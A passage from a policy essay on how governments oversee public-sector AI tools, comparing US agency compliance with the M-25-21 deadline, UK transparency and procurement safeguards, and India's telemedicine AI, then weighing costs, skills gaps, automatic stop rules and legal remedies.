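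US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact AI comply with M-25-21 or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What happened by the deadline or soon after |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended every use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use |
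| NASA | Said its one high-impact tool had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review |
| State | Listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact tools |
| Energy | Reclassified two tools, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact |
| Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and others | Did not reply and had posted no updated inventory |

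The deadline clearly had some effect, since at least two departments withdrew tools. Reclassifying a tool is an easier way to comply than withdrawing it, though it may have been right for Copilot, which mostly helps staff with office work. An agency's silence does not prove that it broke the rules, but the health department is among the silent agencies, and it runs some of the services where a wrong decision does the most harm.

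The British transparency standard is a policy, not a law. Ian Murray, a technology minister, said in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) that the government enforces it through spending controls. A team that asks for money for a tool must first commit to publishing a record. This gives the government strong leverage, but a tool added to software a department already pays for may never need a new budget. Murray also said that no single system counts every AI tool in use across government, so nobody can calculate what share has a record.

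Other British safeguards are late. The Committee of Public Accounts had recommended a framework for buying AI, and in May 2026 the technology department moved the framework's deadline from January to September, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). It also moved the deadline for guidance on how departments report their AI performance from June to December. The department blamed reorganisation and the time needed to do the work properly. Meanwhile, departments could buy AI from 598 suppliers through an existing purchasing system.

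In India, AI use is far ahead of the rules. AI has suggested possible diagnoses to doctors on eSanjeevani, the government's telemedicine service, in more than 282 million consultations since April 2023. The ministry set up SAHI's committee only in January 2026. Think Global Health praises India's approach but acknowledges that several agencies share responsibility for governance and regulators have not always kept pace.

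### Cost, speed, skills and ignored watchdogs

These arrangements cost money, and the fallback route costs the most. In the insurance example, the experts' monthly review would be roughly one full-time job. Keeping enough caseworkers to decide 30,000 of 50,000 applications would cancel 60% of the staff savings the tool might bring. In normal months, these caseworkers could handle appeals and difficult cases, work that has to be done anyway. Several services could also share reserve staff, as long as their tools run on different models and so are less likely to fail together.

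Suppliers and some officials will object that these requirements slow deployment, and people can die when a tool that works is delayed. The objection is sound for low-risk tools. A program that summarises meetings does not need an outside evaluator, and SAHI sensibly proposes minimal compliance for administrative tools. For an eligibility tool, a stop rule could even allow an earlier launch, because the ministry would not need to be certain beforehand that the tool was safe. It would still have to measure the baseline before launch.

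A lack of skills is a more serious obstacle. In 2007 it worried more than 70% of the people who headed departments' project management centres. In 2011 another committee of MPs called the government's reliance on large contractors, combined with weak in-house expertise, a "recipe for rip-offs", according to UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on Government and IT* (2011). The same year, the Committee of Public Accounts found that BT was charging £9 million to install a care records system that NHS bodies outside the National Programme had bought for under £2 million. The Department rejected the conclusion that it had made a bad deal.

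The National Audit Office reports persistent shortages of specialists and says suppliers know much more about the technology than the officials who buy it. A shared national team of evaluators would use scarce specialists better than a separate team in every agency. If that team is too small to check every high-risk tool, the government has good reason to launch fewer.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments ignore watchdogs, as happened in England and Kenya. An automatic pause makes watchdogs harder to ignore, because an official who wants to carry on has to act publicly instead of doing nothing. A determined minister could still override every pause or abolish the rule. Nobody seems to have tested whether automatic pauses work better than ordinary warnings in public services, and the US deadline is probably the closest thing to a trial.

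Legal rights would help where ministers will not act. India's Supreme Court could question CoWIN's booking rule without the health ministry's agreement because the judges were considering people's right to life. A law could give applicants a right to a human decision and let them ask a court to enforce a published stop rule, so that people harmed by a tool would have a way to stop it. Courts are slow and expensive for someone who has just lost health cover, so a free complaints body, such as an ombudsman with power to order a pause, would probably help more people.
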